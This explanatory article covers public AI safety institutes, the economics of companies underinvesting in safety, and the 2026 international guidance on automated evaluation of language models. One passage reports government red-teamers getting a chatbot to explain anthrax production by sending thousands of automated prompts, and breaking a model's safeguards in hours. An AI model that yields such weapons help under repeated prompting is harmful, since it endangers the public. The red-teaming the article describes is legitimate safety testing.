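# Public safety research centres and best practice in fast-moving industries: universities, government institutes and market forces

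## What is a safety hub, and what is a best practice?

Some technologies change faster than legislatures can pass laws or committees can agree on standards. One response is to fund a public research centre that studies the hazards, works out how companies should deal with them, and publishes the results for anyone to use. Governments have been founding such centres for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Nearly all of them lack the power to compel companies to act, so the case for them depends on companies choosing to follow their advice and on the advice arriving while it is still useful.

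In July 2026 a group of these centres, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES), completed its first joint guidance. The Network's members are institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. They met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British member, describes the guidance. It covers the fairly narrow job of running automated tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In such a test, software puts a set of questions to the model and a program, often itself a language model, marks the answers.

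NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) phrases its advice throughout as what evaluators "should" do. For example, they should decide why they are testing before they pick a test, and should check the automatic marking against human judgement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the intended users as third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build, and others who assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance creates no legal duty for any of them.

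A safety hub is a publicly funded centre, in government or at a university, that researches hazards and publishes safety practices but usually cannot compel anyone to follow them. British ministers used the word in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where they promised to make the country "a global hub for safety research". A hub differs from an AI company's safety team because it is publicly funded, and from an intelligence agency that studies the same dangers for its own use because it publishes its work. The second distinction is not always clear. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the British institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

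### From one company's habit to a legal duty

A best practice is a documented way of doing a safety task that informed practitioners judge better than the known alternatives. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. The judgement belongs to particular people at a particular time, and the agreement behind it can be weak. After Network members met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026), the American government's measurement agency, called the outcome a "preliminary consensus". The AI Security Institute wrote in February 2026 that evaluators had not yet settled on best practice for testing whole AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. Even the July document does not settle whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

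Practices also differ in how binding they are. One simple practice is to check that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure before trusting its scores. Researchers call this property construct validity. If the answers to a science quiz were in a model's training data, a high score is poor evidence that the model can do science.

At the bottom of the scale, one company's engineers make this check out of habit and nobody outside knows about it. If most companies in the field do it and expect it of one another, it is an industry norm, whether or not anyone has written it down. Published guidance is a step further up, because outsiders can read, cite and criticise it. Examples include the Network's document, the Canadian institute's advice on reporting test results in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and a set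 of "key practices" for handling incidents during AI training and testing that NIST announced in 2026.

A formal standard takes more work, because a recognised standards body must guide the text through drafting, comment and a vote. A legal duty is at the top of the scale, and a regulator or court can penalise those who neglect the practice.

The European Union has given a requirement similar to the validity check almost the force of law. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as NAAIMES notes in a footnote, a company that evaluates a model has to show that the test is internally sound, that its results carry over to real conditions, and that others could reproduce them. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act underneath it is binding, and signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

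A hospital that buys a chatbot can make a hub's guidance binding on the seller, without any legislation, by writing it into the purchase contract. A practice's position on the scale shows only how hard it is to ignore, not how good it is, because a legislature can require a mediocre method and the best method in a field may be used only inside one laboratory.

### Three kinds of hub

Government testing institutes obtain products and test them for weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example. The New York Times described four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. It passes its findings to the companies so they can try to fix the problems.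 The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests that touch on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. A tester has to know something about weapons to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

Public measurement laboratories work mainly on method. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, typically produces measurement methods that other people can repeat. The American AI institute is part of NIST. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre works with the rest of the agency on guidelines and best practices and helps industry develop voluntary standards. CAISSI also tests models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 2026. This makes it a testing institute within a measurement laboratory, and these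 categories overlap in other countries too.

University-hosted centres employ academics and draw on their university's staff and students. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. It had set up the centre in 2022 for wider research on trustworthy technology. In Canada, a government department runs the AI safety institute, while part of the research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that supports university scientists.

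### Regulators, standards bodies and trade associations

A regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. The UK government wrote that its institute, AISI, "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that ministers later said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. In May 2026 AISI still had no regulatory power.

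In US road safety, by contrast, one agency both does the research and writes the rules. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

Among the AI institutes, only the EU's AI Office comes close to that model. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself and require changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies these articles as the source of the office's enforcement powers. Whether one body should hold both jobs is disputed. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argued that the AI Office was not a true safety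 institute, and that a body which polices companies may find it harder to win their trust. This objection has some force where the hub needs voluntary access to unreleased models, but less where the law can compel access.

Standards bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, resemble hubs in that ISO's standards are voluntary too. Committees of experts draft each ISO standard, and ISO's members, which are national standards organisations, vote on it. This commonly takes about three years, and the result has the backing of many countries and industries. A hub, by contrast, can publish as soon as its own people are satisfied, and it can also run the experiments, which ISO does not do. Hubs and standards bodies exchange drafts and staff time. For example, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists contributions to the joint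 AI committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, among the British institute's activities.

Trade associations also publish guidance, some of it good, but they answer to the companies that pay for them. After the British budget of autumn 2026, techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reviewed what the association had won from its "asks on behalf of industry". One of those requests was more money for AISI, so companies can evidently want a public hub and lobby for one. But a trade association is not itself a hub, because it represents its members when their interests diverge from the public's.

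### The AI institutes

The table gives the most recent budget or staff figure, and its date, for eight of the Network's members. Several of the figures are old. The founding dates for Canada, France and Australia come from an anonymous web page, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, so they are less reliable than the others.

| Institute | Host | Founded | Latest budget or staff | Legal powers over developers |
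|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023, out of a taskforce begun that April | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | None; developers give access voluntarily |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 | $10m a year (November 2026) | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | January 2024 | Over 140 staff, of whom over 40 in the AI safety unit (2026) | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
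| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | S$50m set-up grant (2022) | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years (2024) | None |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | Budget unclear (2024) | None |
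| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | No figure available | None |
| France: INESIA | Several state bodies, among them the computing institute Inria and the measurement laboratory LNE | January 2025 | Budget unclear (2024) | None |

The budgets differ widely. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page, and the institute's funding has kept growing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for it in the government's 2025 spending plans, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, partly for developing technical standards. The American centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in November 2026, although most of the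 leading AI companies are American. The Centre for Future Generations recorded the same American budget for 2024/25. The Singaporean and Canadian budgets also come from that 2024 comparison, so they show what the governments first set aside and may not be close to current spending.

The European AI Office's total of more than 140 staff includes people who have little to do with testing or enforcement. The Commission gave that figure in a parliamentary reply, which Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in 2026. The Commission also lists units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good" in the office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models at 71 people in August 2026, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Even those 71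 include lawyers and compliance staff as well as technical staff, so a direct comparison with AISI's 100-odd technical staff is misleading.

Older documents use other names for these bodies. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (the OECD gives January), and its new mandate put more weight on cyberattacks and other hostile uses. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after the order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator,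 according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Canada's institute is also called CAISI, so an undated reference to "CAISI" may mean either country's.

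## Why might a fast-moving market produce too little safety practice?

The argument for a taxpayer-funded safety hub starts from the claim that companies left to themselves will develop and use fewer safety practices than would be worthwhile. Economists worked out much of the reasoning between 1959 and 1970, in work on scientific research and used cars, and only part of it applies to AI.

### Research that benefits other companies

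In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that private companies spend less on basic research than would be good for society because a company pays the whole cost of a discovery but collects only part of the benefit. The results are often useful in fields far from the company's own business, and other people profit from them. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of this, although he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic findings.

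Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that markets invest too little in research because of the nature of information. Information costs very little to pass on, so society does best if everyone can have it free, but then whoever discovered it cannot earn back the cost. Selling information is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it and have no need to pay afterwards. Patents help only partly, since staff change employers and anyone who uses an idea reveals some of it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose main use is as an input to more research.

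A safety practice is information of this kind. Suppose a practice costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of six companies. No company develops it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4. Together the six would gain 24, so they miss a net gain of 14 if nobody develops it.

The companies could share the cost. If all six paid equally, each would spend about 1.7 and come out about 2.3 ahead. But a company that stayed out while the others went ahead would get the full 4 without paying, so each has a reason to wait. Three companies would be enough to cover the cost, since their joint gain is 12, and a deal among three could hold if each believed that the work would stop if it pulled out. Private cooperation is therefore possible but fragile, because every member would rather let others pay.

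A public hub can end the waiting by spending the 10 itself and publishing the result. Whether this is a good use of public money depends on how many companies use the practice. At a gain of 4 per company, the total gain is 14 more than the cost with six users, 2 more with three, and 2 less with two. These sums leave out the benefit to the general public of avoiding an accident, which may be large.

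Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same reasoning to AI across borders. The sixteen authors include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Chinese universities. In economics, a public good is something, such as a stable climate, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company bears the costs of safety measures itself but cannot capture all the benefits, so companies and states are tempted to rely on one another's spending.

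They also point out that the tools for producing safety may not be public goods. Skilled staff and computing power are scarce, and a state may keep a testing method to itself. When the British institute shares its private research only with certain agencies and companies, it supplies a club good, which many can use at once but only if they are given access. The spillover argument for public funding is strongest for the work that a hub publishes.

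Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that depend on everybody's combined effort, on the weakest contributor, or on the single best one. Developing a safety practice depends mostly on the best contributor, because one good team, such as a hub, can solve the problem for everyone. Using the practice may depend on the weakest, because one careless developer can cause an accident that hurts everybody, and publishing a document does little to stop a developer who ignores it.

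### Quality that buyers cannot see

A safety practice still costs money to use after someone has developed it. Companies would spend that money more readily if customers paid extra for safer products, but customers can only do so if they can tell which products are safer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars, showed how badly a market can work when buyers cannot tell good products from bad.

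In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their used cars and buyers do not. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. If the price drops, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average quality drops too. At any price up to 2, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, and above 2 it is worth an even smaller share, so no cars are sold.

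The AI market has not collapsed in this way. Customers can see fairly quickly whether a chatbot writes good code, and they pay for that. But a narrower point of Akerlof's still applies. When buyers judge each product by the average of its group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group and little to the seller who provided it. A hospital that cannot tell a carefully tested chatbot from a hastily tested one will pay the same for both, and the careful seller bears the extra cost alone.

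A hub can help by publishing a test method that buyers can ask for by name. Someone, perhaps an auditor or insurer, must still check which sellers have used it. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences as existing remedies for hidden quality. He also warned that private institutions that arise to solve the problem can concentrate power, with harmful effects of its own.

Even if better labels let customers see how safe a model is, the spillover problem would remain when the harm falls on outsiders. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

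### Races in which caution costs position

Companies may also neglect precautions they already know how to take, because a rival might get ahead in the meantime. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could push AI companies to underinvest in safety. It treats this as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice can leave all of them worse off. All three authors worked at OpenAI, so the concern came from inside the industry.

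*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this worry. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

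Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es to the team, so the cut brings a gain of εes/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, so the cut also brings a loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

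s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if µ is at least as large as en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one-fifth and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, although in the two-team example with µ and e equal to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 67% whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. The possible increase in danger is awkward for hubs that publish how capable particular models are, since a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Any one hub probably has a small effect, because developers already advertise their own test scores.

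A hub can also reduce how far a team falls behind when it takes more care. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this, but a small change to their formula can represent it. If a better method halves the ground a team loses for each unit of safety, the chosen safety level doubles, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams, the risk falls from 80% to 60%, as much as if their enmity had halved. So a faster or cheaper test can improve safety even if the companies remain as competitive as before.

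These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one prize and one winner, with no customers, courts or regulators, whereas AI companies compete over a series of products and can recover from losing a round. The model is better evidence about which changes raise or lower the pressure to cut corners than about how strong that pressure is.

### When publishing a practice is enough

Whether advice will work depends on why companies are not already doing what it recommends. Two games, again with invented numbers, illustrate this. In each, companies A and B choose separately whether to test a model thoroughly before release or skip the tests. The tables give A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the names swapped.

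The first is a coordination game:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4 | 1 |
| A skips | 3 | 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. The companies can therefore settle into both testing or both skipping. They may get stuck skipping even though both would prefer that both test, because the first to start testing would drop from 2 to 1.

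A hub can get both companies to test without any power to punish them. A will test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test, because at even odds testing and skipping have the same average payoff, 2.5. A published practice gives both companies the same thing to do, and a public commitment from each makes the other more confident that it will test. Coordination is harder with more companies. If A needed all five of its rivals to test, and each decided independently, A would have to be about 87% sure of each one.

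The payoffs change only slightly in the second game, which is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3 | 1 |
| A skips | 4 | 2 |

Now A does better by skipping testing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both tested. Guidance alone fails here because a company can agree with it and still do better by ignoring it, even if its rival promises to test.

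Skipping beats testing by exactly 1 in both columns, so a penalty for skipping or a reward for testing must be worth more than 1 to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty could be a fine, a court award to someone the product has harmed, or the loss of a customer who refuses to buy untested models. The hub could have the same effect, but only if its method cuts the cost of testing by more than 1.

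OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which announced the paper by Askell and colleagues, listed four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, greater transparency, and incentives for standards. Better communication and transparency can be enough to secure cooperation in a coordination game, but cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depends mainly on the incentives.

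The prisoner's dilemma also explains why a company might ask for rules that bind it. Each company gets 3 if both test and 2 if neither does, so each gains from a rule that forces both to test. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a study co-authored by Bueno de Mesquita, who says that common constraints reduce the pressure on AI firms to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would take the same precautions voluntarily.

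Companies probably face both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma at once, over different practices. A shared format for reporting incidents looks like a coordination game, because it is of limited use to a company that adopts it alone and becomes more useful as others join. Holding back a finished model for another month of tests looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because it gives rivals a month's advantage. A hub without legal powers should expect much better results from promoting the reporting format than from promoting the delay.

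### What speed adds

When rivals release better models every few months, a month of testing uses up a good part of the time in which a new model is ahead, so a company loses more by testing than it would in a slow industry. Suppose this lowers the payoff for testing in the coordination game by 1.5. Testing now gives a company 2.5 if its rival also tests and −0.5 if its rival skips, while skipping still gives it 3 and 2 in those cases. Each company therefore does better by skipping whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer the 2.5 from testing together to the 2 they get when both skip. As a result, a hub can no longer solve the problem with advice.

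In the race model, a low µ has a similar effect. It means that teams gain much more ground by taking risks than by being good at the work. Armstrong and colleagues found that as µ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions. They also described how a race might reach that point if it lasts for some time, with each team slightly reducing its precautions in response to the others.

Experience also loses its value sooner in a fast-moving market. In the six-company illustration, suppose each company's gain of 4 arrives as 1 a year for four years. If the technology changes so much that the practice is useful for only two years, each company gains 2 and the six together gain 12, which still covers the cost of 10. If the hub takes the first of those two years to publish, the six gain only 6 and the project is no longer worth doing. Speed therefore strengthens the argument that companies will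 do too little, but weakens the argument that a hub can make up the shortfall. Which effect is larger depends on how long hubs take to publish.

General methods, such as checking that a test measures the right ability, stay useful after the models they were developed on are replaced, but a list of prompts that breaks one chatbot's safeguards may be useless after an update. Companies also have the least reason to pay for general methods, by Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning, because so much of the benefit goes to others. A hub with a small budget will usually get more from general methods than from advice about one model.

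### How far the objections weaken the case

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. An accident can be expensive, and customers can stop buying a brand after a bad experience, which Akerlof counted among the remedies for hidden quality. In the six-company illustration, suppose that one company sells to hospitals and has so much to lose that the practice is worth 11 to it. That company will spend the 10 without help, and a hub that developed the same practice would duplicate its work.

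This objection is strong where harm comes quickly, falls on customers and is easy to trace to the product, but weaker where harm is rare or delayed, or falls on strangers. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Reputation works less well in a fast-moving market too, because experience with last year's model is less useful for judging this year's. And a company that develops a practice for its own protection may keep it secret, leaving five others without something worth 4 to each of them. A hub could then do more good by persuading the company to share the method than by inventing another.

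Public funding might also discourage private work. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to bear the costs and share the results. They add that calling safety a global public good can blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Both are reasons for a hub to concentrate on work that companies would not otherwise do, and not to take over testing that they should pay for themselves.

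The same authors describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which research into how a model works internally may help people supervise it but also help them build a more powerful one. A hub that publishes such research may therefore speed up the race that makes its advice necessary. The problem is smaller for incident procedures or test documentation, which Blomquist and colleagues class as safety work that does not advance capabilities.

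Public funders may also choose badly. Arrow thought that research needed money from governments or others who do not seek a profit, but he admitted that they would find it hard to know how much to spend. He could suggest only that they look at the returns on past research and adjust. His colleague C. J. Hitch, in a comment printed with the paper, gave an example from military aircraft. Before the Second World War, American companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps flew them before choosing a winner. Later the Air Force chose from drawings, because development had become so expensive. Companies promised too much, officials tended to favour the most optimistic proposals, and after the choice no competitor was left to hold the winner to its promises.

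A hub could make a similar mistake by settling on one test method before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. If every company then adopts that method, they all share its flaws. Arrow advised starting research with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. For a hub, that means trying several methods on real models before recommending one, which takes time it may not have in a fast-moving industry.

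The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public funding of research and development but concluded that the evidence supported the usual presumption that markets alone invest too little in scientific and technological knowledge. This is reasonable support for public funding in general, though it applies to safety practice only by analogy and gives much less support to any particular hub. Nelson came to think that "market failure" was an incomplete explanation even for public research that works well, because one institution doing a job badly does not explain why another does it better. A hub also needs a way to find out what works, and companies that will use what it publishes.

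## How does a hub turn experience into a published practice?

The Network's guidance on automated tests took about seven months to go from a meeting to a finished document. In December 2025 the American institute, CAISSI (then called CAISI), hosted the other members in San Diego during NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Companies and technical organisations also sent representatives. On 30 January 2026 the institute released its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, in which evaluators give different models the same fixed set of questions or tasks and compare the scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft drew on the institute's experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations, and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

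Two weeks later the Network published what its members had agreed in San Diego. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should have a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and decide whether to estimate a model's best or everyday performance. They should check the quality of their results, report each test separately and put the main findings in language that non-specialists can follow. They should estimate how uncertain their results are and how far they apply outside the test. Finally, they should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard may work in one and fail in another.

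Few people would argue against any of these. The harder matters were left as five open questions. Should evaluators begin with a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? What should they do first when money is short? What should they keep secret? How flexible should a reporting template be? How should they test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it?

The July document turns part of this consensus into instructions. It has no advice on testing in different languages, although that was one of the eight points, and it leaves out the interpretation of results.

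It also depends heavily on the American draft. NIST acknowledged in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the San Diego consensus reflected many of the American institute's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The July document also builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail at most stages. So the agreement of ten members is weaker evidence than if ten institutes had arrived at the same practices separately.

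Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. In July the Network was still citing it as an initial public draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late November, so nobody outside NIST can say what the comments changed. A final version would show the changes but not the suggestions NIST rejected, because the agency did not plan to publish the comments.

### Deciding what to measure

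NAAIMES begins with the purpose of a test because every later choice depends on it, including how to score the answers. Suppose 20 of 100 job applicants are suitable. One screening tool picks 40 people, of whom 18 are suitable, and another picks 10, of whom 9 are suitable. The first tool finds 90% of the suitable applicants, but more than half of its picks are unsuitable. The second misses more than half of the suitable applicants, but 90% of its picks are suitable. An employer worried about missing good candidates should prefer the first tool, and one with little time for interviews should prefer the second. An evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could make either tool look better.

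The evaluator then defines the ability to be measured, specifically enough that it can be tested and a reader can argue with it. "Can answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough, but "good at science" is too vague. The definition should state what it excludes, so that nobody takes a good score on written questions as evidence of laboratory skill. If an ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. Otherwise, a model might get a chemistry question wrong because it misread a table, and the evaluator would record a weakness in chemistry.

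The July document covers only existing tests, so the next step is to check whether any public benchmark suits the purpose. A benchmark cannot separate the leading models if it is so easy that they all score near the top, or so hard that they all score near the bottom. Its questions may also be so similar that one quirk affects them all. A score of 10% means little until the evaluator knows what people, or older models, score on the same questions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves where they can, and not to rely on the benchmark's description.

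Contamination, when a model has been trained on the test questions, is harder to deal with. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes one remedy in AI 800-2, the "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put into its files. If a model can reproduce the sequence, it has probably been trained on those files. The string can help detect contamination, but it does not stop a developer from training on the questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test set can reduce the risk substantially, partly because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. How much to withhold is still in dispute.

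A program can mark a multiple-choice diagnosis instantly, but it has more trouble judging whether a chatbot explained the diagnosis clearly to a frightened patient. Evaluators who need to mark thousands of answers may therefore favour multiple-choice questions even when the hospital cares about clear explanations. NAAIMES says evaluators should justify automating the marking and compare the program's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

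### Getting a fair score out of a model

A test's protocol covers every procedure, from wording the questions to marking the answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark every model by the same rules, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the marking. Identical wording can still be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another and lower its score. To find out what each model can do, the evaluator may need to adapt the prompt to each one.

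This adapting is part of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator who does too little of this may conclude that a model lacks an ability that any determined user could bring out.

Too much elicitation on the same questions produces the opposite error. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 60%, on 100 questions each. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 67%. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's success rate by about seven percentage points because of luck.

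NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into separate sets to prevent it. The evaluator uses two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, and 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings. The evaluator should not look at the remaining 20–30% during tuning, and uses them only once, for the reported score.

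The same model can score differently depending on settings such as how long it may reason before answering, how random its answers are, which company's servers run it and whether its safeguards are on. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary because of how a provider groups requests. Limits on computing power matter too. DCOD gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so that no system scores higher merely by using more computing power. Evaluators should record all of these settings because readers need them to tell whether two scores are comparable.

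The way evaluators combine repeated attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each of five independent tries, its average score is 30%. It scores 83% if one success is enough, a measure called pass@5, and 16% if at least three tries must succeed. The 83% is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 16% is closer to what a hospital needs to know about a tool that has to be right most of the time. A report that gives one of these figures without explaining the method could mislead either reader.

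### How many questions are enough?

A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly might have scored 55 or 66 on another 100 of the same kind. If p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 60% on 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. On 400 questions the margin is about 5 points, because halving it takes four times as many questions.

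Now suppose that a second model scores 65% on 400 questions. If the two scores come from independent samples, the margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400),

or 6.7 points. The gap of 5 points is smaller than this, so it could be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, an evaluator would need nearly 1,500 questions for each model. NAAIMES recommends this type of calculation, known as a power analysis, for deciding how many questions to use.

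An evaluator who gives both models the same 400 questions can do better by comparing the results question by question. The table shows one way the models could reach 60% and 65%.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 220 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 120 |

The 340 questions on which both models succeed or both fail do not show which model is better. On the other 60, the second model wins 40 to 20. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The margin of error on the 5-point gap also falls to 3.8 points. This is fairly good evidence that the second model is better at questions of this kind. Comparing the models question by question helps less if they fail on different questions. With the same gap but more than about 105 disagreements, this comparison could not show which model is better either.

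The July document does not describe this method, and the Canadian companion paper could steer readers away from it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% range of 74% to 89%. It warns that a model scoring 87 may not be better, because the ranges overlap. That is sensible advice for readers who have only the two totals. But the ranges for 60% and 65% on 400 questions also overlap, and a question-by-question comparison can still show a difference between the models. Evaluators could allow such comparisons by publishing which numbered questions each model got right, without revealing the questions.

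Dividing the questions into sets makes the shortage worse. An evaluator who has 400 questions and follows the suggested split keeps only 80 to 120 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of about 9 to 11 points. NAAIMES adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. An evaluator with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning, but one with a small benchmark has to choose between a well-tuned prompt and a precise score.

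These margins apply when the evaluator wants to know how a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates that aim from measuring accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, as Jamison (2026) describes in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. For the fixed set, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. NIST tried statistical models on the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Jamison notes that this advantage depends on specifying the statistical model correctly.

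Adding questions to a test does not correct a biased marking program. If the program accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model with a true score of 60% will score about 64%, whether the test has 400 questions or 40,000. Only a comparison with human marking would reveal the error.

### Running, logging and debugging

The last stages of the July document read more like a manual for software engineers. Evaluators should label each version of a test so they can trace scores to it, and try a few questions before paying for a full run. They should keep a complete record of the model's inputs, its answers and the marking program's decisions. Ready-made software such as Inspect can do much of this, so evaluators don't have to write their own code and risk introducing mistakes.

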